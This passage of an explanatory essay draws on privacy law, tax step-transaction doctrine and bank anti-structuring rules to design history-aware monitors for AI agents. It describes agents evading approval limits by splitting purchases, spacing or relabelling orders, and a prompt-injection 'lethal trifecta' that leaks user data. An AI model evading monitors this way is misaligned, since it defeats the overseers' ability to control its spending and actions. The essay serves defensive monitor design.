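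The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Kagan's majority opinion gave practical reasons, such as the private visits that two hours can reveal. More fundamentally, she denied that an intrusion must reach a certain size before the Fourth Amendment applies. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still conducted a search. Brett Kavanaugh, one of the four judges behind the 2010 dissent about adding zeros, joined her opinion.

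Kagan also showed in a footnote how easily investigators could get around a time limit. If the limit were six hours, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would separate state and federal investigations of the same crime get twice as much data? Someone could evade a spending cap in the same ways, by waiting for the total to reset or by dividing the actions among several actors.

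The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the evidence against Chatrie will likely remain admissible whatever the Fourth Circuit decides, because courts generally admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith.

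*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may effectively end mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law. That is probably right for phone location data held by companies, since courts no longer need to count days. But aggregation is still part of the reasoning. Kagan worried that officials could choose any few hours from a database that covered all of a person's movements, so the aggregation is in the database even if the police take only a small part of it.

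The Court also distinguished *Knotts* without overruling it, so courts may still have to decide how much tracking is too much when police use older methods on public roads. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on Chatrie's property rights in his data. He asked why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when an officer following the same man for two hours would not be.

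A company could apply the *Chatrie* approach to its own agents by requiring approval for every query to a database of complete customer histories, instead of counting each agent's queries. An agent could not evade that rule by spacing out its queries or dividing them among other agents, but the company would have to review every legitimate query too.

### Kerr's objections

Courts traditionally took police actions one at a time and asked whether each was a search. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), law professor Orin Kerr called this the sequential approach, urged courts to keep it, and set out the main objections to grouping actions together. He thought grouping would raise questions that judges could not answer consistently. Kerr also filed a brief supporting the government in *Chatrie*, *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

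The most basic question is which standard to apply. The opinions in Jones's case contained at least three. The D.C. Circuit asked what a stranger was likely to observe, Alito asked what people expect the police to do, and Sotomayor asked whether the police could learn private details more or less at will. These standards can conflict. For example, tracking a man for a month is far more than people expect of the police, but it may reveal almost nothing private if he only drives to work and back.

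Judges would also have to decide which acts to group. Police might follow a suspect by GPS for five days, watch him in person for three and obtain his phone records for another four. The opinions don't establish whether that is one twelve-day period or three shorter ones, or whether it matters that different agencies did the work.

Duration is hard to judge even when police use only one surveillance method. Courts need to decide how long is too long, whether a break restarts the count, and when the search began. If 28 days of tracking is a search, an officer needs to know on the first day whether to get a warrant, before any tracking has accumulated.

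The last difficulty Kerr raises is the remedy. Courts often exclude evidence that police obtained through an unlawful search. If tracking becomes a search on the tenth day, excluding all ten days would punish the police for nine days that were lawful when they happened, but excluding only the tenth would let them keep most of the combined record. The purchasing agent's manager has a similar problem after the third order, because no single order broke the rule by itself.

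### Replies to Kerr

In *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), Steven Bellovin, Renée Hutchins, Tony Jebara and Sebastian Zimmeck tried to use data to decide where courts should draw the line on the length of location tracking. They drew on machine-learning research in which programs had used people's phone location histories to infer their gender, age, marital status and occupation, and to predict where they would go next. If longer records support inferences that shorter ones do not, a court could draw its line where those inferences become possible, which they suggested was at about a week.

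This is a better basis for a threshold than the length of a police order, because it measures what mosaic theory is about. But the threshold would vary, because predictions usually improve gradually as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on the person, the trait and the program. More detailed records also take less time to reach the threshold. At 101 locations a day, Carpenter's phone records would contain about 700 locations after a week. Google logged Chatrie's location about 720 times a day, and far more precisely, so it would collect as many in one day. A one-week limit suited to one technology could therefore be much too long for another.

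Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, proposed in 2012 that legislatures set fixed time limits. Under his model statute, police would need a warrant to track someone in public for more than 48 hours in total, and a lesser justification to track them for more than 20 minutes. Such limits are somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but police can comply with them because they know them in advance. Because the statute counts total time, police also can't reset the count by pausing the tracking.

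Courts probably also cannot avoid drawing lines by refusing to count hours or days. In his *Chatrie* dissent, Alito agreed that a time limit would raise awkward questions, but he argued that the majority had only replaced them with others. If two hours of phone locations are protected, why not bank records, or a list of someone's online purchases? Courts must then decide which kinds of record are revealing enough to protect, and that may be no easier than deciding how many days of records are.

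### Innocent acts that justify suspicion

Courts also group acts to justify police action, not only to limit it as in the privacy cases. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop, looking in the window and returning to confer, about a dozen times in all. The Supreme Court described "a series of acts, each of them perhaps innocent in itself" that together called for investigation. It upheld the stop and the pat-down, which had turned up guns.

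*United States v. Arvizu* (2002) shows the problem with a court examining each act separately. A Border Patrol agent in Arizona saw a minivan on an unpaved road that smugglers took to avoid a checkpoint, around the time agents changed shifts. The driver slowed down and sat stiffly without looking at the agent. The children in the back had their knees raised, as if their feet were resting on something, and they waved mechanically. The agent stopped the van and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana.

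The Ninth Circuit had considered ten such facts and given seven little or no weight, mostly because each had an innocent explanation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, calling this a "divide-and-conquer" analysis that *Terry* did not allow. Any one of the facts might well be innocent, but all of them were fairly unlikely to appear together by coincidence. The Ninth Circuit's approach was much like that of a per-action monitor, which discards each piece of evidence before considering it with the others.

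These cases give only limited support for acting on combined evidence, because they concern reasonable suspicion, a low standard that justifies a brief stop and some questions but not an arrest or a conviction. Likewise, three similar orders in one morning may be a good reason to ask the purchasing agent's user what they are for, but a poor reason to accuse anyone of evading a limit.

Investigators may also decide afterwards which facts were suspicious. Justice Marshall made this point in his dissent in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), a case about a drug courier at an airport, citing earlier cases in which agents had found it suspicious that a passenger left the plane first, last or in the middle. If every position counts as suspicious, a passenger's position can't help distinguish couriers from other passengers. A monitor that searches a long record for anything odd can make the same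 mistake, much faster than a customs officer.

### Three tests from tax law

Tax courts have the most developed rules for combining transactions. Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court can ignore the formal divisions between the steps of a deal and tax it as a whole. Courts use three tests to decide when to do this.

- **End result:** The court combines the steps if the parties intended them from the start as parts of a plan to reach one outcome.
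- **Interdependence:** The court combines the steps if one of them would have been pointless without the others.
- **Binding commitment:** The court combines the steps only if the parties were already obliged to take the later ones when they took the first.

The last test comes from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), in which a telephone company distributed a majority of the shares in a new company in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The Supreme Court refused to treat the 1961 distribution as the first step of a larger transaction because nothing had obliged the telephone company to distribute the rest.

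Two tax disputes involving McDonald's show that the outcome can depend on which test a court applies and what the parties intended. In 1973, McDonald's acquired restaurants from a group of franchise owners in exchange for its own shares, and the owners sold the shares about six months later. The Tax Court treated the exchange and the sale as separate transactions. In 1982 the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision and treated them as one, although the owners had never been obliged to sell. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), another group of owners made a similar exchange and also sold most of their shares within months. The Tax Court kept the steps separate because it found that these owners had meant to keep their shares when they made the deal.

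The three tests give different results for the purchasing agent's three orders, which total $28,000, depending on what the agent is buying and why. In the table, the "parts" work only when assembled, while each "workstation" is useful by itself.

| How the three orders came about | End result | Interdependence | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has signed a contract to buy all three parts | Combine | Combine | Combine |
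| The agent plans to buy all three parts but could stop after the first | Combine | Combine | Separate |
| A manager refuses a request for three workstations, so the agent orders them one at a time | Combine | Separate | Separate |
| The agent orders one part, discovers that it is useless alone, and orders the other two | Separate | Combine | Separate |
| Three departments each ask for a workstation for their own use | Separate | Separate | Separate |

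The refused workstations case is the clearest evasion in the table, and only the end-result test catches it. But that test depends on intent, so a monitor would need evidence beyond the orders, such as the manager's refusal.

Interdependence is easier to check automatically, because a monitor could use a product catalogue to see which parts need each other. This test would also combine the orders of the agent that found out too late that it needed two more parts. Combining them is a mistake if the rule bans only deliberate splitting, but not if it requires a manager to approve every $28,000 system.

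The binding-commitment test would produce the fewest false alarms, but it is almost useless against deliberate evasion, because anyone who wants to split a purchase can avoid signing a contract for the whole.

In *True v. United States* (1999), the Tenth Circuit said that satisfying any one of the tests is enough for separate acts to count as one. A monitor that followed this rule would combine the orders in every row of the table except the last. It would catch more splits than a monitor using one test, but it would also raise every false alarm that any of the tests would raise alone.

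Tax judges have a large advantage over a monitor because they usually see the completed series. When the purchasing agent places its first order for $9,400, the monitor may have no second order to compare it with. The monitor can wait or ask the agent what else it intends to buy. If the agent says "nothing" and then orders a matching part an hour later, that answer is useful evidence of what it had planned.

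### What carries over to monitoring agents

Kerr's questions about grouping, period and threshold apply to any aggregate monitor, and its designer should answer them before the agent starts work. Otherwise a reviewer who already suspects a violation can choose whichever grouping produces one. A reviewer could make three ordinary orders look like a split by adding an unrelated purchase from the previous month, or hide a real split by grouping the orders by seller. Fixed rules also let honest users know in advance when they need approval.

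The purchasing company's 30-day grouping should include orders for the same system from every agent and employee. This addresses Kagan's example, in which two investigations each get a separate allowance. The 30 days should also be a rolling period, so that the monitor adds each new order to those from the previous 30 days. A cap that resets at midnight would allow one order at 11:50 p.m. and another at 12:10 a.m. because it would count them separately. An agent could still wait 31 days between orders, so the company has to decide how long a wait should be enough to avoid grouping.

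The constitutional case law mostly does not apply to a private company reviewing its own agent's purchases, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government. The company generally needs no warrant to combine its records, although the privacy of people whose data the agent handles is a separate matter.

A company also has more freedom than a court in choosing its limits. A judge who rules that seven days of tracking is a search but six is not must find a basis for that line in the Constitution. A company can choose $10,000 and 30 days because they seem sensible, and change them next quarter if they stop too many orders for printers. Its mistakes are often easier to correct as well. Wrongly holding an order may cause the buyer to lose an afternoon, whereas a court that groups acts wrongly can let a robber go free or allow the police to follow an innocent person for a month. This justifies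 a lower threshold for holding an order, but not for disciplining the employee who requested it.

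## How banks detect deposits split to avoid a reporting limit

US banks face the same problem as the purchasing agent's monitor. They receive a customer's deposits one at a time and must judge whether the deposits belong together without knowing how many more will come. Banks must report large cash transactions by law, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the report. Over more than fifty years, Congress, regulators and banks have built an aggregate monitor to catch these customers, and auditors and researchers have measured some of its errors.

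### A daily total and a ban on splitting

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to help investigators find money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money. Under the Act, when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, the bank files a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A busy restaurant may generate one every week, and filing one doesn't mean the bank suspects the customer.

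The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires banks to treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Two such deposits of $6,000 on the same day require a report. Banks total deposits and withdrawals separately. A weekend deposit counts towards the next business day, so $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday also require a report. Deposits at different branches are added together too, because eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the government's online text of the rule, treats all of a bank's US branches as one institution.

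A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday never exceeds the $10,000 daily limit. Congress dealt with this in 1986 by banning such splitting, known as structuring. The law, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. § 5324), applies to anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading" the report. According to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly by FinCEN and four other regulators, the ban covers cash transactions of any amount, on one or more days, at one or more banks, even if the total doesn't exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

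The two rules therefore need different evidence. A bank can apply the daily limit by arithmetic, but it has to infer a customer's purpose.

### What Ratzlaf had to know

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues and guarantees, without reporting it. A casino employee then took him to local banks. Banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

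Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports. But the penalty clause at the time applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", and he argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. Appeals courts had all rejected this kind of argument until one accepted it in 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him by a 5–4 vote and reversed his conviction.

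Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, thought that people could split cash deposits for reasons that were not obviously wicked. A shop owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. She also recalled an example the Court had given more than a century earlier, when cheques for $20 or more carried a two-cent tax. A careful man who owed $20 could legally avoid the tax by paying with two $10 cheques.

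Congress responded by removing the willfulness requirement for structuring. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the current penalty clause applies to "whoever violates this section". The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. According to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, a 2017 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), prosecutors must still prove that the person split the transactions, knew that banks had to report cash above $10,000, and intended to prevent the report.

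Ginsburg's shop owner would therefore be guilty today. A neighbour could have an identical bank statement and still be innocent, if they deposit $9,500 twice a week because that is what the till holds.

### From a deposit to a suspicious activity report

Detection starts with verifying each customer's identity when the customer opens an account. Banks also record taxpayer identification numbers when they report cash, which lets them total deposits by person instead of by account. Opening a second account under the same name therefore doesn't help a customer avoid the reporting limit.

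Deposits by businesses are harder to combine, because one person can own several companies. FinCEN (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank should combine their cash deposits if it finds that they don't operate separately, for example because they share staff and premises or one company regularly pays another's bills from its account. This compromise is sensible because always combining deposits from companies with a common owner would produce reports about unrelated businesses, while never doing so would let an owner avoid the limit by registering another company.

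The bank then totals each customer's cash over periods longer than a day. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's examination manual, which US regulators use to inspect banks, gives examples of suitable filters. One flags cash transactions somewhat below the limit, such as those between $7,000 and $10,000. Another flags smaller transactions, of perhaps $3,000 each, that add up to a substantial sum, such as $30,000, within 15 days. The second filter matters because a customer who knows that banks look for $9,500 deposits can easily make smaller ones.

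The bank also compares the activity with the customer's usual business. Frequent cash deposits are normal for a car wash but odd for a law firm. The customer's own past is often a better guide than the type of business. However, a customer who slowly increases their deposits also raises the level the bank treats as normal.

When a filter matches, the system alerts an analyst, who can check what the customer does for a living, review other accounts and ask branch staff what they remember. The bank must file a suspicious activity report if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid a cash report. It must file within 30 days of first detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 if it has no suspect. The law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report. The bank usually accepts the deposits in the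 meantime, so investigators learn about the splitting but the system rarely prevents it.

In October 2025, FinCEN told banks that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The guidance did not change the law, and banks may still use automated filters to find such amounts. But an analyst needs another reason to suspect evasion, such as a customer who asks a cashier about the limit and then takes back part of the cash. The Treasury's announcement (FinCEN, 2025) presented the guidance as part of an effort to spend less on low-value activity.

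The same guidance says that banks need not start a separate review of a customer after filing a report, or document a decision not to file one. This saves work, but a bank that keeps no record of why it cleared an alert may lose an example of innocent behaviour that it could have used to improve its filters.

### Six customers and four rules

Suppose a bank applies the daily reporting rule and three filters of its own:

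- **Near the limit:** three or more cash deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000 within 15 days.
- **15-day total:** cash deposits of $10,000 or less that add up to at least $30,000 within 15 days.
- **Unusual for the customer:** at least three times the customer's normal cash deposits for a 15-day period.

The restaurant in the table deposits about the same amount every week. The other customers normally deposit about $2,000 in cash every 15 days.

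| Deposits | Daily total | Near the limit | 15-day total | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 and $5,500 at two branches on one day | Report | – | – | Alert |
| $9,500 on each of four days within two weeks | – | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| $3,200 on each of ten business days in a row | – | – | Alert | Alert |
| $9,900 once, after selling a car | – | – | – | Alert |
| $9,500 twice a week for years, from a restaurant | – | Alert | Alert | – |
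| $5,000 at each of four banks on one day | – | – | – | – |

The daily rule catches only the first customer, who may not have been trying to avoid the reporting limit. The second customer's pattern is the easiest to detect because it matches all three of the bank's filters. The third customer avoids the near-limit filter by making smaller deposits, but their total still reveals the pattern.

A bank could reduce false alarms by flagging only customers who match two filters. This would clear the person who sold a car but not the restaurant, which matches two filters whether its owner is Ginsburg's shop owner or the innocent neighbour. Trusting every customer whose deposits had not changed would clear both owners. An analyst could learn more from the restaurant's daily takings. If they vary between $2,000 and $6,000 but every deposit is $9,500, somebody is choosing how much to deposit.

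The last customer evades every check, much as Ratzlaf could have. The four deposits total $20,000 and are a crime if the customer made them to avoid a report, but each bank receives only one unremarkable deposit, so no bank can solve the problem by improving its own filters.

### How many alerts are useful

US institutions filed about 20.8 million currency transaction reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in the 2023 fiscal year. Structuring has long been one of the most common reasons for filing suspicious activity reports.

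Most alerts do not lead to a suspicious activity report. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, 19 large banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Several alerts can contribute to one report, so the share of alerts that contributed to a report may be higher than one in 25. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The survey covers every kind of suspected crime, and banks that want lighter compliance duties have a reason to publicise its results.

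The estimate that only one alert in 25 leads to a report fits with research cited in *Project Hertha*, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The research suggests that many banks' alert systems have "false positive rates" as high as 95%, which here means the share of alerts that are wrong, not the share of innocent customers that banks flag.

Nobody knows the recall of these systems, because nobody has a list of all the structuring that happens. The report on the BIS experiment cites an estimate by Europol, the European police agency, that authorities intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit money. This is a weak guide to recall, because the police may never recover the money even when a bank correctly reports the crime.

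### Seizures from people whose money was legal

The government can legally seize structured money, and civil forfeiture lets it keep the money without convicting the owner of a crime. In fiscal years 2012 through 2015, the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, used this process to seize assets worth $130.6 million in 649 investigations based mainly on structuring.

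TIGTA examined a random sample of these cases from 2012 to 2014 and could determine the source of the money in 278 of them. In 252 of those, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from or was used for any crime other than the alleged structuring. Most of these cases involved businesses that handle cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. IRS investigators established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

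The evidence for a seizure was mainly the pattern of deposits or withdrawals. IRS agents generally interviewed the owners after the seizure, often on the same day and before the owners knew their money had been seized. In 54 investigations, the owner gave a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no sign that the agents had considered it.

Structuring is illegal whatever the source of the money, so the 91% figure does not mean that 91% of the alerts were false. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes the head of the IRS division making the same legal point in his reply. TIGTA called the pattern of transactions in many of the cases "compelling", and many owners had probably split their deposits on purpose. But a monitor can detect rule violations accurately and still fail at what the rule is for. The programme's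 stated aim was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that measure it mostly seized money from the wrong people.

Agencies can justify seizing first because an owner who learns of an investigation can empty the account. But they also had a financial interest in acting quickly. By September 2015, the government had kept $57.5 million from these seizures, of which $25.3 million had gone to federal, state and local agencies. Few owners fought back in court, and only one of the 252 took the case as far as a judge's decision. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

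In October 2014, the month the *New York Times* reported on the seizures, the IRS changed its policy so that it would no longer seize legally earned money for structuring alone unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior official approved. Structuring investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 in the next. In 2016, the IRS began writing to about 1,900 past owners of seized money to tell them they could ask for it back. Congress put a similar restriction into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime.

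These reforms changed only how much evidence the government needs before it takes someone's money. Banks still look for the same patterns and file the same reports.

### What banks gain by pooling data

If a customer splits deposits across four banks, only someone who can combine the banks' records can see the pattern. The Bank for International Settlements has tested two ways of combining records, using artificial data because no researcher has real records from many banks with every crime labelled.

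The first experiment, BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023), hid money-laundering schemes among simulated payments between more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. Fixed rules that examined one institution at a time caught at most 25% of the launderers. The best model, which also examined the connections between accounts, caught about 80% with data from all six countries. Replacing the rules with machine-learning models cut false positives by about 40% within single institutions and by about 75% with data from a whole country.

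Pooling data explains only part of the rise from 25% to 80%. Aurora's machine-learning models caught more than twice as many launderers as the rules did even when both used only a single institution's data. Banks could therefore get much of the improvement by replacing their rules, without sharing any data.

*Project Hertha* separates the two effects better because it used the same type of model with and without the shared information. The simulation covered a country modelled on the UK, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. About 1% of the accounts took part in laundering, and each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest. The table shows the share of illicit accounts the models found.

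| Who monitors | All schemes | Kinds of scheme absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 44% | 33% |
| The payment system alone | 39% | 31% |
| Banks that also use the payment system's risk scores | 49% | 41% |

The gain of five percentage points is much smaller than Aurora's headline result. Even with the shared scores, about half of the flagged accounts must have been innocent, since the models flagged roughly as many accounts as there were illicit ones. But the payment system achieved its 39% using only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and codes in place of the names of the sender and receiver. It gave the banks risk scores instead of the underlying data. The banks benefited most when they learned from past investigations which kinds of case the scores were useful for. Merging the two sets of scores worked less well.

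Sharing helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at many banks, and much less with schemes that used few accounts and mixed cash with other kinds of payment. This limits its use against structuring, because cash deposits do not pass through an electronic payment system. To catch a customer who deposits $5,000 at each of four banks, the banks would have to pool their cash records, which Hertha did not test.

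Hertha also compared models trained on labelled examples of laundering with anomaly detectors, which flag unusual accounts. Using only the payment system's data, the trained models found 39% of the illicit accounts and the anomaly detectors found 6%. For kinds of scheme that were missing from the labelled examples, the figures were 31% and 5%. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts flagged by the anomaly detectors were innocent, because most unusual behaviour is harmless.

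Both experiments probably overstate how well the trained models work. Experts designed the artificial schemes, so the training and test examples came from the same people's ideas about how criminals behave. Real launderers also change their methods when banks catch them, while Aurora assumed the patterns stay the same.

### The limit in 2026

The $10,000 limit dates from the early 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $80,000 in today's money. Inflation has since pushed more ordinary transactions above it. A Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise the limit to $30,000 and adjust it every five years. It would also raise the minimum for most suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000.

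FinCEN proposed a broad rewrite of banks' anti-money-laundering duties on April 7, 2026. Under the proposal, regulators would judge banks more by how effectively they deal with serious risks and less by technical compliance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The proposal left the reporting limits unchanged, and in June the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote that it was "deeply disappointed" by this. By September, the Treasury was considering raising the limits and letting banks treat long-standing customers more leniently, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

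In parts of Texas and New Mexico, the government has lowered the limit for cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses, which have to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). Someone who wants to move $9,000 there without a report needs at least ten transactions instead of one. That makes splitting more tedious and easier to notice, but the businesses have to file reports on large numbers of people who are just cashing their wages.

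Changing the reporting limit also makes the filters less reliable. If the limit rose to $30,000, a series of $9,500 deposits would no longer suggest evasion, but a model trained on the banks' past cases would still flag deposits just under the old limit. A company that changes its agent's purchasing limit will probably have the same problem.

Another proposal affects how banks connect accounts. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) reports that on November 19, FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks to verify a business customer's owners again each time the business opens another account. FinCEN estimates that businesses open about 5.5 million accounts a year. Fewer checks would save banks much work, but a bank that relies on an old record may miss a change of owner and then add together cash deposits from the wrong companies.

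### What agent monitoring could copy

The most useful feature to copy is the pairing of a numerical limit with a ban on evading it. A company can tell its purchasing agent to get approval for orders above $10,000 and not to divide a purchase to stay below that amount. Under the second instruction, the model that split a $2,000 transfer could not have claimed that splitting was allowed. The company still needs the numerical rule because it can enforce that rule without working out what anybody intended.

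Banks total deposits across accounts and branches, but a bank has to add up only the transactions it *knows* belong together, which gives it little reason to find out more. A company that totals purchases across all its agents can set its own rules, so it should require its systems to keep the records needed to connect orders.

Like a bank, an agent monitor can run several filters that cover different lengths of time, but it has two advantages. It can often find evidence in the agent's run of why the agent split a purchase, and it can hold an order for an hour while somebody asks about it. A bank usually learns of a split after it has accepted the cash, and it may take another month to report it.

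The results from Hertha suggest that agent monitors need labelled examples of real violations, which hardly anyone has yet. Companies should therefore record how each investigation ended, including those that cleared the agent. The October 2025 guidance lets banks skip that record, but a company with a new monitor needs it.

Other features of the bank system will be harder to apply to AI agents. Banks can total deposits by person because they check identity documents and a second legal identity is hard to get. A company can usually identify the employees who use its own agents, but a public AI service often can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same customer. Someone who can easily open new accounts can therefore restart the total from zero with each one.

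The threat of prison also prevents much deposit splitting that the filters would miss, including splitting across several banks. Similarly, an employee who tells an agent to split a purchase can be fired. But if the agent split the purchase on its own initiative, there may be nobody with the intent to evade that a structuring law requires, and punishing the employee would not deter further splitting. The company can only restrict, retrain or replace the agent.

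The reporting duty applies to every US bank, so a customer cannot avoid it by choosing a bank that does not monitor deposits. No comparable duty covers all AI services, so if one service begins to connect a user's requests, the user can carry out the rest of the plan on another.

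## Rules that apply to an agent's whole history

A bank's rule for reporting daily cash totals is a rule about history, because whether a $6,000 deposit triggers a report depends on what the customer deposited earlier that day. Computer scientists have studied rules like this for decades, and since late 2025 several research groups have built systems that apply them to AI agents.

### Stopping a run at the first forbidden step

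Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies exactly which rules can be enforced just by watching a program's steps and stopping it in time. His monitor is an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads each step and uses that state as its memory. If the memory and the next step together would break the rule, the monitor stops the program before that step happens. For the purchasing agent, the memory could be a running total.

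Basin (2012) summarises Schneider's result as two conditions. First, the monitor must be able to determine whether a run complies by inspecting that run alone. Second, a run that complies must also have complied at every earlier point, so nothing the agent does later can undo a violation. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties.

The rule "No more than $10,000 without prior approval" meets both conditions. If the company let a manager approve an order afterward, with no deadline, the rule would fail the second condition, because the approval might still come and the monitor would have no grounds to refuse an unapproved order. A rule against the scheduling assistant leaking its user's secrets through its offers fails the first condition, because only a comparison of several runs reveals the leak.

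A monitor can detect a missed deadline but can't prevent one by stopping the agent. For example, if the agent must file a receipt within a day of each order, the deadline will still pass while the agent is stopped.

### The Chinese Wall

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall, a well-known rule that prevents conflicts of interest by taking past actions into account. Young's *The Chinese Wall Policy* gives the example of a lawyer who advises American Airlines. She should not also advise United Airlines, but she can advise McDonald's.

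The Chinese Wall rule sorts companies into classes of competitors, such as airlines or banks. In *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, Sandhu writes that a consultant can access information about at most one company in each class. The consultant can start with any airline, but after that can't access information about the others.

A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because both airlines' files are open to the consultant at the start. A per-action monitor would have to allow access to both or refuse both. Enforcing the rule requires storing only one entry for each person and class.

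Brewer and Nash also considered leaks through a third company's files. Suppose one agent works for American and McDonald's, and another for United and McDonald's. Both obey the rule on reading, but if the first copies American's plans into a McDonald's folder, the second can read them there. The model therefore restricts writing too. Broadly, someone who can read one company's confidential files may not write to another company's. This restriction matters for AI agents because they often pass work to each other through shared files.

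### Three formulas

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 for reasoning about programs. The formulas below use three of its operators, written as words: ALWAYS (at every step), ONCE (at some earlier step) and EVENTUALLY (at some later step). The arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be too".

`ALWAYS (refund → ONCE approval)`

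This formula requires an approval before any refund. But it has a loophole, because a single approval covers every refund that follows. A variable closes it by tying each approval to a particular order:

`ALWAYS (refund(order) → ONCE approval(order))`

The third formula requires the agent to send a confirmation after each refund:

`ALWAYS (refund → EVENTUALLY confirmation)`

A rule that the agent must eventually confirm a refund is not a safety property, because the agent might still confirm it at any point before the run ends. A monitor therefore never has grounds to refuse a step. It can only remind the agent and record a violation if the run ends without a confirmation.

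### The purchasing rule as a formula

Suppose the company decides that orders to one supplier over 30 days may not exceed $10,000 without prior approval. In the formula, *s* is the supplier:

`ALWAYS (order(s) → total30(s) ≤ $10,000 OR ONCE30 approval(s, total30(s)))`

Here `total30(s)` is the proposed order plus all orders the monitor has accepted for that supplier in the previous 30 days. `ONCE30` means "at some point in the last 30 days". The approval has to cover the new total. Otherwise, a manager's approval of a $12,000 printer would also cover anything else the agent bought from that supplier in the next 30 days.

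The table shows how the rule applies to the three-part computer system and to two unrelated purchases. Each set of orders goes to a single supplier within 30 days, and no manager has approved any of them.

| Proposed order | 30-day total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First computer part, $9,400 | $9,400 | Accept |
| Second computer part, $9,300 | $18,700 | Refuse |
| Third computer part, $9,300 | $18,700 | Refuse |
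| Printers for one department, $6,000 | $6,000 | Accept |
| Chairs for another department, $5,000 | $11,000 | Refuse |

The monitor stops the split by refusing the second order. It does not count the refused order, so it refuses the third for the same reason.

The monitor also blocks the chair purchase, although nobody split a purchase. The US Army's rule on split purchases allows two orders of exactly these amounts if the buyer did not know about the second request when placing the first. If the company wants a manager to review all large spending with one supplier, the refusal is correct. If it only wants to prevent deliberate splitting, the refusal is a false alarm, which the formula can't avoid because it doesn't include what the buyer knew or needed.

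The rule also misses some splits, because an agent that buys each part from a different supplier never exceeds $10,000 with any of them. The company could total orders by project instead, which would catch that split and allow the chair purchases. But then someone has to label each order with its project, and an agent trying to avoid the limit could choose labels that keep each project's total under it.

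### Limits on combining abilities

Rules about history can also limit which abilities an agent combines. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email. An agent with all three abilities might therefore follow hidden instructions to send the stranger its user's data. Removing any one of the abilities prevents this attack.

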